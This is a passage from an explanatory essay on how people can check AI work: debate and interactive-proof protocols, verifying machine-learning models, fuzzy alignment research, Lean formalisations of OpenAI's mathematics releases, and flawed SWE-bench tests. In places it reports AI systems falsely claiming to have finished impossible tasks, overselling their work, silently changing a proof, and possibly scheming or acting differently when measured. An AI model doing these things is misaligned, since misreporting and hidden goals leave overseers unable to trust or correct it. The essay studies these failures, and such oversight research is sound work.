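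This makes the protocol sound against provers with unlimited computing power, without cryptographic assumptions. After reading the circuit once in advance, the verifier can check any number of inputs. Each check takes time nearly proportional to the length of the input and output plus $1/\varepsilon$, and the number of questions to the judge is again proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if the prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can save a file elsewhere or leave a message for another agent could keep track of the questions.

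The researchers tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six of the pixels that make up the digit, and it classified 59.4% of random six-pixel views correctly. Each computation ran the classifier on many views of one image and reported whether more than half of the outputs matched a proposed digit. The researchers varied the number of views from $2^8$ to $2^{26}$ and ran the protocol with a chance of error below one in a trillion.

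| Views in the computation | Judge queries by the verifier | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46.2 | 117 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The figures are medians, and the times are multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly. Over all sizes tested, the median number of judge queries stayed between 74 and 80, as the theory predicts, because the typical robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. The verifier became faster than direct computation at about seven million views. With a real judge, it would probably have done so with far fewer views, since the researchers had stored the classifier's answers beforehand and looking one up took almost no time.

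The experiment shows that the protocol runs and that its resource use grows as expected, but not that this task needs it. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the result of the vote without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is useful when a computation processes the judge's answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the computations in this experiment did neither.

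The researchers selected the 50 images partly because their votes were robust at the smallest size. They also chose the views at random, whereas debaters would pick the ones that suited them. They didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although the verifier does this before every query and a large model's state takes time to copy.

### Votes, chains and the last small question

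Many tasks are much less robust than a vote. If the prover claims that the lawyer would accept every clause, one false verdict is enough to hide a bad clause. The rule of $2/\varepsilon$ checks then requires 20,000 checks for 10,000 clauses. A single error can also invalidate a mathematical proof, make a program insecure or spoil a contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

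Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against honest mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 10,000 clauses and all five reject one clause. The prover can reverse the majority on that clause by falsifying three of the 50,000 answers. That is 0.006% of the answers, compared with 0.01% with one lawyer, so the computation is less robust. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a general method and which realistic tasks are robust enough.

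People could instead settle for a weaker claim, such as that the lawyer would accept at least 95% of the clauses. If she would accept 99%, this claim is robust, and a few hundred spot checks can support it. But the 1% she would reject may include the clause with the misplaced comma.

Supporters of these methods answer that a result that depends on every judgement means little when the judges make mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of a population's answers with their parity, which one error can reverse. They are right about parity, but the argument is less convincing for proofs, bridges and security reviews, where people care whether any step is wrong. People in these fields deal with human error by making each step very reliable, and they still check whether any step is wrong.

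Debate can handle such chains as long as the judges are consistent, because the critic only has to find the one bad step. But when judgements vary, the number of questions grows as $K^2$. For the claim that each of 10,000 clauses is acceptable, $K$ can be as high as 10,000, which makes $K^2$ 100 million. Prover–estimator debate requires stability for a similar reason. So fragile arguments are hard for all these methods when human judgements vary, and debate handles them best when judgements are consistent. Mathematics is a natural example of consistent judgement, though a machine can often do the checking there.

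The judge's last question may also be longer than it looks. A clause on page 3 can depend on a definition on page 200, so the lawyer has to see both. If she needs the whole contract to judge one clause, $\ell$ is the length of the contract, and reading the question takes as long as reading the contract.

The owner must also understand the question, even though the debaters do the search and most of the reasoning for her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate over a large change to a program that narrows to which version of a library the company is running, which a person can quickly look up. A debate over the café's sandwiches might narrow to whether the owner should divide the rent among products by sales or by counter space. That is a much smaller question than whether the sandwiches lose money, but an owner who doesn't understand overheads can't answer it.

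The debaters could try to teach it to the judge, and each could criticise the other's explanation. This might work well in practice, but the theorems don't cover it. They model the judge as an oracle whose answers, or at least the probabilities of those answers, are fixed before the debate begins, so we can't use them to determine whether a judge who learns from the debaters will learn the right thing.

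The verifier in Chen and colleagues' protocols also has an exact description of the computation and lacks only the time or power to do it. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the verifier has no such description, as when people train an AI system to do work they don't know how to do themselves.

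## What if nobody can write down what counts as a right answer?

### The best refrigerator

Each verifier described so far has either a formula that settles whether an answer is right or a judge whose verdict counts as correct by definition. Wentworth thinks people often have neither. In the discussion around *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), his post about where he and Christiano disagree, he argues that most real-world problems lie outside NP.

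His example is buying the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. He says that to put this question in NP, he would have to write a circuit of logic gates that some input satisfies if and only if a particular refrigerator is the best. He has no idea how to write one, and a perfect simulation of him inside the circuit wouldn't help. The simulation could show what he would say he wants or what he would buy, but he thinks neither is the same as what he values in the long run.

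A proof would not help him either. If an AI system gave him a formal proof that a certain model is the best, a computer could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. But some premises must describe his values, for example that he cares more about quiet than about running costs. Wentworth says he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether those premises are right.

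Two of his other examples are less extreme. In one, a company's product works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. One worker makes a backup connector as well as he can, but the product fails, and finding the faulty part would be a large project. So even in hindsight, he cannot tell whether he did his job correctly. In the other, someone reads a biology paper and wonders whether its main result is true. She can look for signs of made-up data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to settle the matter. In both cases people know roughly what would make the answer right but lack the evidence to check it. With the refrigerator, more evidence would not be enough, because the buyer does not know what to test for.

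### A question that is not yet a computational problem

One reader replied that Wentworth was using the word "problem" in two senses. To a complexity theorist, a problem is a mathematical question about a precisely described input, such as whether a formula has a solution. Given unlimited time, you can usually answer it by trying every possibility. But nobody can describe any procedure, however slow, that finds the best refrigerator by Wentworth's long-term values. If he could write down a quick way to score refrigerators, he could easily score every model on sale and take the highest. So the task isn't a computational problem at all, and complexity classes don't apply to it.

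If a shop sells 60 refrigerators and one of them is the best for Wentworth, then a suitable circuit exists. It is one of 60 very simple circuits, each of which accepts a single model and rejects the other 59. His difficulty is that he can't tell which one it is. Complexity theorists ask how much computation a well-defined task takes, which does not measure this difficulty.

The reader contrasted the refrigerator with counting the solutions of a formula, and said that verifying such a count is generally believed to be hard. That is true if the prover can only hand over a written proof, but the sum-check protocol can verify the count by letting the verifier ask random questions. This correction strengthens the reader's point, because no protocol can check a choice among even 60 refrigerators until somebody says what "best" means, although a laptop questioning a powerful enough prover could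 check a count over $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

So neither P ≠ NP nor IP = PSPACE is evidence for or against the claim that people can judge such a choice. People often recognise a good answer without being able to write a rule for it, so even if most real problems lie outside NP, as Wentworth claims, their answers may not be hard to check.

### Buyers who could not build what they buy

Christiano argues from experience instead that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist, for example, can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, even in areas that nobody has formalised yet. It is also much easier to test a quantum computer than to build one. He adds that a machine-learning paper may not contain enough information to judge it, so the reader may need the code or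 an independent replication, and that a customer who orders software should get clear explanations and good tests with it. He has less objective evidence for philosophy or ideas about alignment, but he thinks these too are easier to evaluate than to produce, particularly if they come with a convincing justification.

Another reader added shopping examples like Leike's. He can tell that a water bottle is watertight, or that a pepper grinder grinds pepper.

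Wentworth accepts that some properties of most things are easy to check, but argues that these don't include all the properties people care about. He writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that if he picked a random object in his home and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. He has often sat at a desk until his neck was sore, and realised only after some examination that the screen's position made him hold his neck at an awkward angle. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix faults that buyers don't notice.

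He and Christiano have also argued about single-hose portable air conditioners. These machines cool a room while pumping some of its air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. A buyer standing in front of one feels only the cold air.

One reader objected that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim. Christiano says that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy. A hidden fault in a refrigerator counts against his claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the fault.

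That is a good reason to buy a refrigerator rather than build one, because almost nobody could build a better one. But a regulator who has to decide whether a company may release a very capable AI system can also refuse, so she needs checking to be easy enough to rely on, not just easier than building the system. Wentworth says that even if most properties are easy to verify, one that is hard to verify is enough to prevent safe delegation if people's survival depends on it. Experience with bottles and pepper grinders can't show whether advanced AI systems have such a property.

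### What the checker has to go on

A buyer may need very different ways to answer the several questions that most purchases raise. She can use a thermometer to check a refrigerator against a rule, such as that it must keep milk below 4 °C. She can see at a glance whether it looks right in her kitchen, though she might not be able to say why. She can judge whether it will last ten years from the repair records of similar models, which are examples labelled with the right answer. She may have no reliable way to tell whether it is the best choice by her long-term values.

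The proof results give her different amounts of help with these questions:

| What the checker has | Another example | What the proof results offer |
|---|---|---|
| A formal rule | A Sudoku, or a theorem written in Lean | Quick checking of witnesses, and interactive proofs for everything in PSPACE |
| Reliable recognition, case by case | A lawyer judging clauses | Quick confirmation of a single flaw; debate, or spot checks if the result is robust |
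| Correctly labelled examples only | Past patients with known diagnoses | Statistical checks, which sometimes need far less data than learning |
| Disputed or missing criteria | What an experiment implies about future AI systems | No guarantee until somebody supplies a criterion |

People can reliably recognise some things without having a rule for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telling whether a picture contains a bus. An oracle is a reasonable model of a judge who can do this, so results that hold relative to every oracle apply to that judge.

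A formal rule can sometimes replace recognition, but writing the rule can take a lot of work. A customer who orders an app could write a formal specification and have a computer prove that the code meets it. Wentworth says that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code, even for a customer who knows exactly what she wants.

### Checking a model against examples

Suppose a hospital buys a program that predicts from a test reading whether a patient has a certain disease. The company that made the program trained it on a very large number of patients. The hospital knows the diagnoses of far fewer and wants to find out whether the program is any good. The hospital can only take samples from a population, whereas in sum-check the prover and the verifier both have the whole formula. A proof that the company ran its training software as promised would not be enough,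 since the company might have used skewed data.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, worked out when a verifier in this position can get by with less data than the prover. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the population, and let the loss $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ be the probability that a program $h$ is wrong about a random patient. The company chooses from a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible programs, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{H})$ is the lowest loss that programs in the class can achieve. The hospital wants a program with

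$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le L_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Completeness and soundness then apply to the claim that the company's program meets this standard.

Checking is easy if the hospital knows that some program in the class makes no mistakes. With a margin of 10%, it could test the company's program on 1,850 random patients and accept it if it gets at most 7.5% of them wrong. A program with a true error rate of 5% would pass and one with an error rate above 10% would fail, each with probability at least 90%. The hospital can use the same test for every class, but the number of examples the company needs for learning grows with the class's VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of cases that programs in the class can label in every possible way. Since $d$ can be arbitrarily large, learning can require arbitrarily more examples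 than checking.

Usually nobody knows how well the best program could do. If the company's program is wrong about 15% of patients, that might be superb or terrible, depending on how predictable the disease is. The hospital can measure the 15% for itself, but it is harder to confirm that no other program in the class would do much better. That claim covers every program in the class, just as the claim that a piece of code has no flaw covers every possible flaw.

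The company can sometimes supply a short certificate. Suppose each program in the class predicts the disease for every reading above some cut-off. The company reports that 14% of all patients have a reading below 40 and have the disease, while another 14% have a reading above 60 and do not have it. Any cut-off of 40 or more gets everyone in the first group wrong, and any cut-off of 60 or less gets everyone in the second group wrong. Every cut-off is in at least one of these ranges, so none can have an error rate below 14%. The hospital can estimate both percentages from a modest sample, and then it knows that an error rate of 15% is close to the best possible.

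Now suppose the program has a separate cut-off for each of $d$ groups of patients. To learn them all, the company needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. It can then send the hospital a certificate for every group. The hospital compares the overall pattern of cases in its sample with the pattern the certificates predict, which takes only about $\sqrt{d}$ examples. Testing each certificate separately would take about as many examples as the company needed. With 10,000 groups, the comparison takes 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

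In return, the hospital must accept a looser guarantee: the loss is at most twice the best possible plus $\varepsilon$. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the looser guarantee doesn't explain the saving, because learning a program that meets it still takes roughly $d$ examples, and so does estimating the best possible loss without a prover.

A prover can also let the verifier use data that is easier to collect. Suppose the prover can run experiments, choosing any combination of conditions and observing the outcome, while the verifier sees only random cases, with every combination equally likely. Theorists believe that nobody can efficiently learn a broad class of functions, including decision trees, from random cases alone. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, the verifier runs a learning algorithm that needs experiments and asks the prover to carry them out. To detect a dishonest prover,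 the verifier mixes in experiments whose outcomes it already has from its own random cases.

A prover can save the verifier only so much data. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that when nobody knows the best possible loss, the verifier needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives further protocols for checking with less data than learning requires, but for some classes there is almost no saving.

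Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one such class. Its programs classify a list of about $d^2$ possible cases, and each answers "yes" to exactly half of them and "no" to the rest. Suppose the right answer is always "yes". Then every program is wrong on half of the cases, and the best program is wrong on the half that comes up least often. To recognise it, the verifier has to tell the rare cases from the common ones, which it can't do with far fewer than $d$ examples because it sees hardly any case twice. This remains true even if the prover knows all the frequencies, because the verifier would need just as many examples to confirm them. Learning the class also takes about $d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

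The hospital in these examples can check the program without knowing how the company found it or anything about the disease, but it needs correct diagnoses for a sample of patients who resemble those it will treat. If the diagnoses record what doctors believed rather than what patients had, the same protocol will certify a program that predicts those beliefs well.

### Judges who disagree or change their minds

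Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol for varying judgement remains sound when judges disagree. But it establishes how many people would see a flaw in a study, which may not show whether the study has one.

Whether the difference matters depends on why people disagree. Suppose 101 judges vote on a question and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception reduces each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding judges makes it less reliable. A protocol could report the majority's view accurately in both cases.

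A judge who would change her mind raises a different difficulty. The café owner believed that her sandwiches made money until somebody explained overheads. We can still model her as an oracle if each question includes everything she has been told. Let $A(q,e)=1$ if she accepts claim $q$ after hearing explanation $e$. Her answers are fixed again, but now they can differ for the same claim. If the prover chooses the explanation, it can convince her whenever

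$$\exists e\; A(q,e)=1.$$

This condition might hold for the claim that the sandwiches lose money and, given a different explanation, for the claim that they make money. So her acceptance can't define which claim is right.

Debate might help, because each side could attack the other's explanation. But we want to know what the owner would conclude if she understood everything relevant. That might be a good criterion, but nobody can query it, because the only owner we can ask doesn't yet understand. Wentworth has the same difficulty with his refrigerator. Anyone can ask him what he wants or watch what he buys. An oracle could represent either his answers or his purchases, and a protocol could be sound with respect to that oracle, but neither oracle would answer his question.

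Sometimes people can wait to see whether an answer was right. One reader of Wentworth's post listed zeppelins, pigeon-guided bombs and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that looked good until people had spent years developing them. Waiting may be too dangerous with a very capable AI system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. The most direct way to learn how a system behaves when it could do serious harm is to give it the opportunity.

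### Research that reviewers approve of

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan like Leike's, in which AI agents do more and more of the research on aligning their successors. Each generation helps to produce a safety assessment of the next, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

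They call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria, so that reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks, such as spotting a bus, are easy to supervise. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed, so people's approval does not show that an answer is correct. For example, most physicists in the 19th century believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the ether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

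Training agents to win approval can make this worse. Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain an obvious mistake and another 10 a subtle one, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes but only 10% of the subtle ones. The reviewers will approve one paper with an obvious mistake and nine with subtle ones. Agents trained on these verdicts have far less incentive to avoid subtle mistakes than obvious ones. The agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to a model that it is being tested.

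AI agents already present their work as better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems often oversell their work, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. But Bowkis and colleagues say many errors are still relatively easy to catch, so these cases are only weak evidence that reviewers will be fooled.

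The assessment can be wrong even if every paper is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming but all depend on the same assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.002%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, a scheming agent would produce the same results as one that is not scheming. Then the odds are only about 10 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 9%.

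Existing oversight protocols offer limited help because, according to Bowkis and colleagues, they assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. But experts may disagree about some subtasks, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on a specially trained model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Breaking up the task is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether that is true of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues also think existing protocols lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on shared assumptions.

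One reader replied that people will know AI-written research is unreliable and give it less weight. Millions of such papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence. This is plausible if people know how much to discount the research, and if they doubt the assumption the papers share as well as each separate paper. In the example of the ten papers, suppose people discount only the separate papers, treating each result as 1.5 times as likely without scheming as with it, instead of three times. They would still put the probability of scheming at about 2%, when it should be 9%.

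Leike gave other answers when Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, put similar concerns to him. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which will let them correct errors that the models share. He also thinks that most of the small judgement calls in research don't matter very much. But he agreed that improving models at fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points, and that researchers have made little progress on it.

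The problem is also more serious for some kinds of research than others. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where people check ideas mainly by thinking about them. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that science has generally progressed, but they credit this to repeated testing, which corrected mistakes that individual scientists had missed. The record of evaluating normal science is therefore most reassuring about experiments that people can safely repeat, and less reassuring about a judgement that has to be right before anyone deploys a system.

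An engineer who tests physical AI systems suggested that people could make more of the task measurable by listing the situations that matter, recording which ones they have tested, and looking for kinds of situation they have missed. Many smaller checks would then replace one vague judgement about whether a system behaves acceptably. But the engineer conceded that this would not show whether a test is relevant to alignment, and that the hardest part is still dealing with systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them.

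Another option is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that they also do well on tasks that people can't. For example, agents could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before they design new ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether the skill carries over without being able to evaluate the harder task. The hospital had a similar problem. It could check a program's predictions for patients whose diagnoses it knew, but it would learn little from this about the program's accuracy on a different group of patients whose diagnoses nobody could establish.

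## What goes wrong when a formal test stands in for the real goal?

Mathematicians can usually say exactly what they want proved, so the case for checking without insight is strongest in mathematics. Even there, someone has to turn the question people care about into a formal specification, and the specification may not match the question. Programmers face the same problem when they use tests to decide whether code is good.

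### What Lean checks

A proof in Lean is code that spells out every logical step. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the program that checks the steps, called the kernel, is deliberately small so that people can audit it. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. A writer who can't complete a step can put the word "sorry" in its place, but Lean reports the gap.

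Lean's kernel does not check whether a formal theorem is the one people wanted to prove. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a paper on methods for building models of physical systems from data, an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the researchers checked that each formal statement matched their original result.

Formal statements are usually much shorter than their proofs. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science, each with a Lean proof. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. Someone who reads only the statements doesn't repeat the search or follow the reasoning, but she still needs to understand the concepts the statements use.

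She also can't assume that the Lean proof follows the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but at $x=0$ the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1. ChatGPT silently used the right factorisation, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, so Lean verified the theorem but not the argument ChatGPT had been given.

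Something similar happened with a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in a finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest estimate in Lean needs five. Elsewhere both the estimate and the argument for it differ. They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The differences don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper, or use one of its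 intermediate results, still has to check the paper's proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI states in its repository that about 42% of the main results have Lean versions, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes.

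Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

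Checking those takes ordinary expert reading, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven were relevant, and one of them had a Lean proof.

Even with a Lean proof, people still have to compare the statement it proves with the manuscript. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did a preliminary review of 201 main theorems from 173 of OpenAI's Lean projects. They relied mostly on descriptions in the Lean files and had not independently checked those descriptions against the manuscripts, so the review can't yet show how many statements match the manuscripts.

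They describe one mismatch in detail. A manuscript claims that a certain two-dimensional shape exists, built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean theorem leaves out the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional, so the shape could also contain solid tetrahedra or higher-dimensional pieces. The theorem is therefore weaker than the manuscript's claim. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its own notes on the project.

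A reader could easily miss that the Lean theorem doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional. The theorem consists of the words "main : MainStatement", so she has to look up MainStatement, then the kind of shape it mentions, then every condition on that shape, because any of these definitions could contain the requirement. One definition includes a number $n$, but this counts the shape's corners, not its dimensions. Another mentions triangles, but only to restrict how a path may move across the shape. An AI reviewer with access to the whole project reported that the statement matched the intended theorem. Shen and colleagues wrote software that follows the definitions a statement depends on and ignores the proofs, which reduced the project's 4,550 declarations to 24. A reader of those 24 still has to understand what would make such a shape two-dimensional.

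### An Erdős problem that was too easy

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

In November 2025 Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved the formal statement of Erdős problem 124 in Lean on its own. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, announced this on a forum for Lean users and asked whether it was a big deal. Buzzard replied 41 minutes later that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who had run Aristotle, believed the formal statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the problem on Bloom's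 website.

The mistake predated the website. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that without this condition, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion.

The problem asks which whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of certain bases, for example 3, 4 and 7. In the version that Aristotle proved, each base can also contribute the number 1, which is its zeroth power. The available numbers, in order, are then

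$$1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, \ldots$$

Under Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries in such a list if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. The entry 49 meets the second condition, for example, because the earlier entries add up to 69. The harder version, which Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996, excludes the 1s, so the criterion no longer applies.

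Lean correctly accepted Aristotle's proof, and even a perfect translation of either faulty paper into Lean would have had the same defect. To find the error, people had to compare all three papers and know enough number theory to recognise that one version was easy. According to Tao, nobody had noticed the missing condition until Alexeev applied Aristotle to the problem. The proof's shortness was a clue, since a short solution to a problem experts consider hard often means that the problem was misstated.

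AI systems have also solved Erdős problems in their intended form. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. The system produced a Lean proof, which Sothanaphan then translated into ordinary mathematics. For this problem too, people had revised the formal statement to capture the intended problem.

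Sometimes several formal statements can reasonably go by the same name. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. One form of the conjecture is that, for some constant $C$, the number of pairs never exceeds $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, lists a disproof of this form. According to its notes, a Lean benchmark requires a stronger result, in which the number of pairs exceeds $n$ by a fixed power, as in $n^{1.01}$. Because $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the number of pairs could exceed the first limit without exceeding $n$ by a fixed power. Both results are disproofs of "the unit-distance conjecture", and a reader has to understand these growth rates to tell which one she has been given.

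### Who can tell that a statement is wrong

Misstatements are fairly common. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translated 20 papers into Lean. Four experts compared all 494 statements with the originals and found that 21 of them, about 4%, had changed the meaning, even though Lean had accepted every proof.

People make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI models found mistakes in 11 of 50 formalisations that people had written by hand and already reviewed. For seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as printed because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

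Some misstatements are easy for a machine to confirm. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, the theorem is true only because nothing can satisfy them, and a computer can check a proof of the contradiction. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including theorems of this kind. But it also describes a statement in kinetic theory, the mathematics of gases, that Lean had accepted. A human reviewer noticed that the statement held only trivially, because the class of functions it concerned contained only the function that is zero everywhere.

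Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can certify that a formal statement means what people intended. To compare the two mechanically, it would need a formal version of the intention, and somebody would then have to judge whether that version matched what people meant. They are right that the checking has to end in a judgement rather than a proof. But their argument doesn't exclude AI systems that make such judgements well, and the 11 mistakes that AI found after human reviewers had missed them show that fallible AI judgement can already be useful.

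AI models are not yet reliable enough to replace people in checking whether a formal statement matches its informal version. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 197 formal statements from real Lean projects. The best model was right 82.7% of the time, while calling every statement a mismatch would have scored 56%. Even the 82.7% may be misleading, because another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers and a person decided only the cases it was unsure about.

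Bastounis and colleagues add that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than deciding whether programs halt. This limits any method that must handle every possible text. But a checker can reject an ambiguous statement and require a clearer one, just as it can reject a program that might not halt.

Finding people qualified to check the statements may be a more practical difficulty. The statements in OpenAI's August release contain 218 new definitions. In some cases the project could instead have used definitions from Lean's shared library that many mathematicians had already examined. One result concerns Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about whether certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Its statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 of the new definitions. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right person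 could read it in an afternoon. But judging whether the definitions match what specialists mean takes somebody who knows the subject, reads Lean fluently and is willing to spend days on it. According to the project's records, only AI agents had reviewed the release.

A critic soon claimed that the groups in the Connes result lacked a required property, and others disagreed. The formal statement did include the property, so reading it could not settle the dispute. Kallel and El Louadi, who take no side, report that the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that a separate construction has since confirmed that the conjecture is false, though it does not reproduce OpenAI's stronger claim of infinitely many counterexamples.

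Sienicki and Sienicki also examined 18 assessments of the ten August results and found no confirmed error in a main result. This is only modestly reassuring, because the assessments came from their own project and several checked only part of a proof. One reviewer's objection was based on a misstated formula. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was sound for the altered formula but did not apply to the one in the manuscript.

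### Code that passes its tests

Most software has no formal specification. Programmers usually test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expect. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for AI coding, uses such tests to grade AI systems on 500 real tasks from open-source projects. The AI system reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that it has not seen, which come from the human developers' original change for that task.

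In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because its models often failed them. It concluded that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that could reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One set of tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

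The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that were hard for its models. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, were flawed. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, were broken. The company has an interest in these findings, since faulty tests would help explain its models' failures. Still, anyone can check whether a task description mentions a function name that the tests require.

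These flaws are failures of completeness, because an honest solver can do what the description asks and still fail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has studied the opposite error, in which code passes but isn't good enough to use.

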